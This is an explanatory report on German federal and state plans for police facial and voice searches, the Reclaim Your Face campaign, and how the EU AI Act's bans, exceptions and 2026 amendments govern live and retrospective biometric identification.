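Eight experts addressed the interior committee on 21 September. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) describes views ranging from approval, in part with requests for changes, to complete rejection. netzpolitik.org's headline, *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (Köver, 2026), translates as "Experts consider bills unconstitutional". This is too sweeping, since Köver reports that the police representatives supported the plans, almost all the others wanted improvements, and some wanted to drop the new powers entirely.

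Martina Link, vice-president of the BKA, welcomed that the bills do not prescribe a particular technology. She said the police could use outside providers such as PimEyes instead of collecting and storing public images themselves, which the EU's AI Act forbids. Köver replies in the article that these providers break the same regulation when they build their collections, so the BKA would be relying on their breach.

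Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch told the committee that the bills would make it technically possible to track everyone in public. Her organisation argues that a face search needs a mass database, and that the AI Act prohibits building one by gathering images indiscriminately. The Bundestag's research service concluded that the search cannot work without such a database, as did an expert opinion commissioned by AlgorithmWatch. The research service's conclusion carries more weight because the service has no stake in the campaign.

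Link's proposal does not really contradict this, because if PimEyes does the matching, it also holds the database. The dispute is about whether the police may use a collection that they would not be allowed to build. Sombetzki also expects the duty to delete data to achieve little, since people would have to assume that their faces and voices were in the database anyway. Even if the police delete the results of a search, the provider still needs its stored templates for later searches.

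The government relies on earlier constitutional rulings about video surveillance and number-plate readers, but Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at a federal university for public administration, considers them inapplicable to internet images. He also found the conditions and procedural safeguards in the bills inadequate. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte sees serious problems under both constitutional and EU law. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP defended the bills, saying they distinguish clearly between public data and protected private communication and allow access to sensitive data only for a specific reason.

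The Bundesrat has been more accommodating than in 2024. In June it raised no objections to the third bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026). The Bundestag does not appear to have passed any of the three bills by early December 2026. Four days after the hearing, it approved the Federal Police Act, a separate law covered in n-tv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026). On 23 November netzpolitik.org still described police use of face search engines as a government plan.

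### Berlin, Ulm and Rosenheim

Some states have acted before the federal parliament. In December 2025 Berlin's parliament passed the *Gesetz zur Reform des Berliner Polizei- und Ordnungsrechts* (2025), which its interior committee had recommended in November. The law allows the city's police to compare faces and voices with material from the internet. Opponents have since challenged it as unconstitutional. Their case could clarify what the constitution requires of such searches, although the federal bills have their own conditions. Jennissen sees these federal and state laws as an attempt to turn the internet into a police database.

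The dispute in Ulm concerns images the police already had. Five pro-Palestinian activists are on trial over a break-in at a site of the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems. A state criminal police officer testified that he had also analysed pictures of a registered demonstration. Besides two of the defendants, he identified four people with no known connection to the case. According to Rochel's article, which draws on a Stuttgart newspaper and a defence lawyer, the file contains their photographs, names, dates of birth and addresses. One note contains speculation that a demonstrator took part because they were born in Gaza.

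The officer said he had followed a "principle of completeness" and checked whom else the computer could recognise. David Werdermann, a lawyer at the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, replied that no such principle allows the police to identify everyone who has demonstrated alongside a suspect. He considers the searches unlawful without concrete signs that the four were accomplices. The police declined to comment on the ongoing trial. If the account is accurate, a search for a few suspects widened to include bystanders, as critics of the Hamburg database had feared.

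The third case concerns a face search by political opponents, which a protester tried to prevent, rather than one by police. A student whom the site calls Tim wore a beret, sunglasses and a medical mask at a protest in Rosenheim in July 2025 so that opponents could not film him and identify him with a face search engine. Schwarzbeck (2026) reports in *Ein Mensch muss ins Gefängnis, weil er sein Gesicht schützte* that a court fined him 60 daily rates for covering his face. According to the headline, he must go to prison for protecting his face. More precisely, he faces prison because he says he cannot pay the fine and has chosen not to let friends or a support group pay it for him.

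His legal argument is stronger than the outcome suggests. The Bundestag's research service believes the ban on face coverings applies only when demonstrators want to avoid identification by the police, and a court in Germersheim acquitted a masked demonstrator on that reasoning in 2019. Tim also thinks he took off his mask when the police checked his identity. If other courts follow the Germersheim ruling, demonstrators could legally cover their faces to avoid private face searches, but they would still have to convince a judge that they weren't hiding from the police.

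## The Reclaim Your Face campaign and the exceptions in the EU AI Act

German police laws on facial recognition must comply with the EU's AI Act. While the EU institutions negotiated the Act, a European coalition called Reclaim Your Face campaigned for a complete ban on biometric mass surveillance, its term for monitoring that captures everyone's faces or other bodily features in public. The Act bans live identification by police, with three exceptions, and restricts searches of recordings much less.

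### The campaign and its citizens' initiative

European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups, leads the Reclaim Your Face coalition, which launched its campaign in November 2020. The coalition's central demand was a new EU law, and on 7 January 2021 the European Commission registered the proposal as a European Citizens' Initiative. According to the Commission's *New initiative ban biometric mass surveillance practices registered* (2021), the organisers wanted a permanent end to indiscriminate and arbitrarily targeted uses of biometric data that can lead to mass surveillance.

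A European Citizens' Initiative is a formal petition to the European Commission. Organisers normally have a year to collect one million signatures. They must also reach a minimum number in at least seven member states, based on each country's seats in the European Parliament. People who sign have to give personal data so that national authorities can verify their signatures, which is awkward for a privacy campaign. If an initiative succeeds, the Commission must respond within six months, but it may decline to propose a law.

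The coalition began collecting signatures on 17 February 2021, as EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together for a future* (2021) announced, and stopped on 1 August 2022. On 2 May 2022, the counter on the Reclaim Your Face website stood at 70,864. The final count was "almost 80 thousand", according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), with almost 30,000 of them from Germany. The total was about 8 percent of the threshold, so the Commission did not have to respond.

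The organisers point out that they campaigned during a pandemic and refused to use targeted advertising on social media. Six of the 90 initiatives had reached a million signatures by then, and all six had used such advertising. The organisers also quote an unnamed insider at an EU advisory committee who called their initiative the "most politically powerful ECI ever", a claim outsiders cannot check. Any influence the campaign had came from lobbying members of parliament and from local disputes. After the local chapter of the Chaos Computer Club complained, for instance, the authorities in Karlsruhe dropped a plan for cameras that analyse behaviour.

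netzpolitik.org was not a listed member of the coalition. Its name is missing from the members, partners and supporters in Reclaim Your Face's *New petition calls Europeans to unite for their future*, and also from the lists on the campaign's website in May 2022. There are personal and political ties, however. The Chaos Computer Club, for which Constanze Kurz speaks, was one of the leading members, and AlgorithmWatch, whose 2026 petition the site promoted, was a partner.

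### From the Commission's draft to the December 2023 deal

The Commission's draft of April 2021 already banned live identification by police in public places, with exceptions. Slides from that year in the Council of the EU's document register list three "absolute" bans, on harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring by authorities, and list live identification separately. Reclaim Your Face took credit for getting a ban into the draft but said it did not go far enough.

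In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, and in October Parliament demanded the same in a non-binding resolution. But in November the member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, were widening the exceptions. According to a progress report quoted in Statewatch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, they had extended the permitted purposes and clarified that others could use the systems on behalf of the police.

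Germany's new coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP promised that same month to rule out biometric recognition in public. The campaigners called this the strongest commitment in Europe so far. Germany still approved the final Act, including its exceptions, along with the other governments in 2024. Later that year the same coalition proposed giving German police new face search powers.

Parliament took its strictest position in June 2023, when it voted for a full ban on live biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. It wanted searches of recordings to require a judge's approval. Parliament, Council and Commission reached a deal that December after more than 30 hours of talks. Police use of biometrics had been one of the largest obstacles, according to Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics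 use after marathon negotiation*. Svenja Hahn, who negotiated for Parliament's liberal group, opposed the compromise on biometrics, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024). Parliament passed the law in March 2024.

### The member states' wish list

Shortly after the deal, netzpolitik.org published a text the Council had put forward during the final talks. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* described it as evidence of what the governments had hoped to push through. The document supports this on several points, but it is not purely a list of demands, since some passages carry the note "draft agreement" and the section on live identification draws on discussions with Parliament. It sets out a joint position, so it doesn't show what Germany or any other single country wanted.

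The table compares the main proposals on biometrics with the law as adopted.

| Subject | Council's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification | Banned with three exceptions, one covering 19 types of crime | Banned with three exceptions, one covering 16 types of crime |
| Live use in an emergency | Police apply for approval within 48 hours | Police apply for approval within 24 hours |
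| Searching recordings | High-risk rules and a duty to notify authorities | High-risk rules, and approval for some searches |
| Sorting people by race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Allowed if the trait has a direct link to a specific crime or threat | Banned, but with an exemption for sorting biometric data in law enforcement |
| Emotion recognition | Banned only at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | The same |
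| Scraping face images without a target | Banned | Banned |

EU governments got most of what they wanted on live identification, including the exceptions that Parliament had voted to abolish. Parliament shortened the emergency deadline, and the list of crimes no longer includes computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. The Council also wanted to let police in urgent cases postpone assessing how a system affects fundamental rights, but the final text lets them postpone only registering the system.

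Henning wrote before the final wording existed and said so. Two outcomes he cautiously reported later changed or turned out to be incomplete. Parliament had apparently won the dispute over sorting people by sensitive traits, but the adopted ban still allows some police use. Searches of recordings were supposed to be limited to convicted people and suspects in serious crimes. *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, by the Pirate Party politician Patrick Breyer, reported that this limit disappeared while officials were drafting the final text.

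### When the Act allows live identification

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of live remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible places. The ban covers only the use of such systems, as the German regulator explains in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, so companies may still develop and sell them. Police may use one only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

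- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent danger to someone's life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- to find or identify a person suspected of one of 16 types of crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

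None of these exceptions gives the police a power by itself. Each member state must first pass a law specifying which of the purposes it permits, and without such a law the ban applies in full. *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas, Verfassungsblog, 2024) also concludes that states can use the exceptions only through national law.

The police must then complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in a section of an EU database that only the Commission and the national supervisory authorities can see. For each use, they must weigh the harm that could occur without the system against the consequences for everyone it affects.

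A court or an independent administrative authority has to approve each use in advance and limit its duration, area and targets. In an emergency the police may start immediately, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they have to stop at once and delete the data and results. The police must also report each use to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. Nobody may make a decision with adverse legal effects for a person based on a match alone.

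### Recordings and scraped images

The Act does not ban retrospective identification. It classifies the systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight, and Article 26(10) adds special rules for the police. To search for a specific person who is suspected or convicted of an offence, they need approval from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They may obtain it in advance or within 48 hours of starting the search, even when there is no emergency.

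The provision has a large gap. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 26.10*, police need no approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption probably covers many of the searches German police run in their own photograph database.

Article 26(10) still prohibits untargeted searches. Every search must be linked to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of an offence or a specific missing person. Member states may also pass stricter rules, under a clause the Council had proposed.

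Article 5(1)(e) separately bans selling or using AI systems that create or expand face databases by untargeted scraping, meaning the mass collection of face images from the internet or from surveillance footage. The ban covers building a database but doesn't mention searching one that somebody else has built, which is why the German dispute over PimEyes and other outside providers is possible. Because the ban includes surveillance footage, it could also apply to databases like the one in Hamburg, although the police there could argue that their collection was targeted because they had selected the recordings by place and date.

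### One suspect, two searches

Suppose the police suspect a man of an armed robbery and know his name and face. They want to look for him on a station's live cameras and in last week's recordings from the same cameras.

| | Live feed | Last week's recording |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point in the Act | Banned unless national law adopts the exception for suspects | Allowed under the high-risk rules |
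| Offences | 16 types with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Approval | In advance; in an emergency, application within 24 hours | In advance or within 48 hours, without an emergency |
| If he were suspected of shoplifting | Banned | Allowed |
| Whose faces the software compares | Everyone who passes during the search | Everyone visible in the recording |

The difference is greater if the robber is unknown. Investigators can compare a still from the recording with their photograph database without any approval under Article 26(10). To search for the person in that still on live cameras, they would need the national law, the assessment and the authorisation. The federal police could not run the live search at German stations, because their new law leaves out people wanted only for a past crime. Police also need a legal basis for processing biometric data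 from recordings, because the Act does not replace data protection law.

The Act treats live systems more strictly because, according to its recitals, a match has an immediate effect, which leaves little opportunity for checks or corrections. This is a good reason to add safeguards for live searches, but a weak one for relaxing them when police search recordings. Giannini and Tas argue that retrospective searches may be more intrusive because they can draw on more data and more time, and because demonstrators have to fear identification even months later. The last row of the table supports their argument, since both kinds of search process the faces of uninvolved people.

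The boundary between the two regimes is also vague. *EU draft law promoting facial recognition*, an article in the online retailer Galaxus' magazine, reports that Svenja Hahn told netzpolitik.org it was unclear when an evaluation counts as retrospective and that a few minutes' delay might be enough. The Act's definition of live identification includes short delays to prevent such evasion, but it does not specify how many minutes count as short. Hahn also complained that even minor offences could justify a search, which fits the adopted wording if the offences are criminal. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi added that offences differ between countries, citing abortion in Poland.

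### What changed in 2026

The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left the wording of Articles 5(1)(e), 5(1)(h) and 26(10) unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 26, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For biometric systems, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Until then, Article 26(10) does not require police to obtain approval, although national law may. The regulation also postponed the detailed article on fundamental rights impact assessments to the same date, even though Article 5 already requires such an assessment for live identification.

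Public authorities have even more time to comply, until 2 August 2030, if a model was on the market before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly. The same applies to copies of that model bought later. The face search software that the BKA introduced in September 2024 could therefore remain outside Article 26(10) for almost six years after its introduction, unless its developer redesigns it.

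### Whether the exceptions invite expansion

Breyer, like the site's writers, expects surveillance to spread. He warned that the Act prepares the way for biometric mass surveillance wherever a government decides to introduce it.

Giannini and Tas support this concern with a closer reading of the exceptions. They note that the 16 types of crime have no common European definition, so the police may be able to search for a suspect in one country but not in another. But their examples show inconsistency more clearly than expansion. They write that Italy has not made the crimes tried by the International Criminal Court punishable under its own law, so Italian police could not use the exception for them.

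Their objection to the exception for threats is more convincing. The police know whom they are looking for when a child has been abducted, but they may not after a bomb threat. The Act requires only a "specifically targeted individual", who need not be a suspect. Giannini and Tas consider this term vague enough to cover people who are not under investigation. National law can narrow it, as the German federal act does by requiring specific facts that make a terrorist offence likely.

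They also worry that the Act could weaken data protection. An EU directive allows police to process biometric data only under strict conditions, but the Act's rules on live identification take precedence over it. In theory, police could rely on the Act where national law contains no proper legal basis. But they also point out that states need a national law to use the exceptions, and that this law could supply the missing basis.

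Other lawyers read the text more favourably. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the three exceptions narrow. Asress Gikay, a legal scholar at Brunel University, rejected a complete ban during the negotiations in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*. Even among the campaigners, EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* welcomes the EU's acceptance that some uses of AI deserve a ban and describes legal ways to challenge the remaining uses.

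The exceptions let the police scan many people, but only to look for a narrow set of them. Once a station has the equipment, a longer watchlist requires a change in the law but little new technology.

Germany's record supports both sides. Frankfurt was using biometric recognition in public, and the Bundestag had approved it for the federal police, less than five years after a governing coalition promised to rule it out. But the federal act adopts only some of the exceptions the EU permits, and omits the one for suspects, which probably has the most potential targets. The Bundestag could add that exception by amending the act without the EU's consent, though Germany would have to notify the Commission of the new rules within 30 days.
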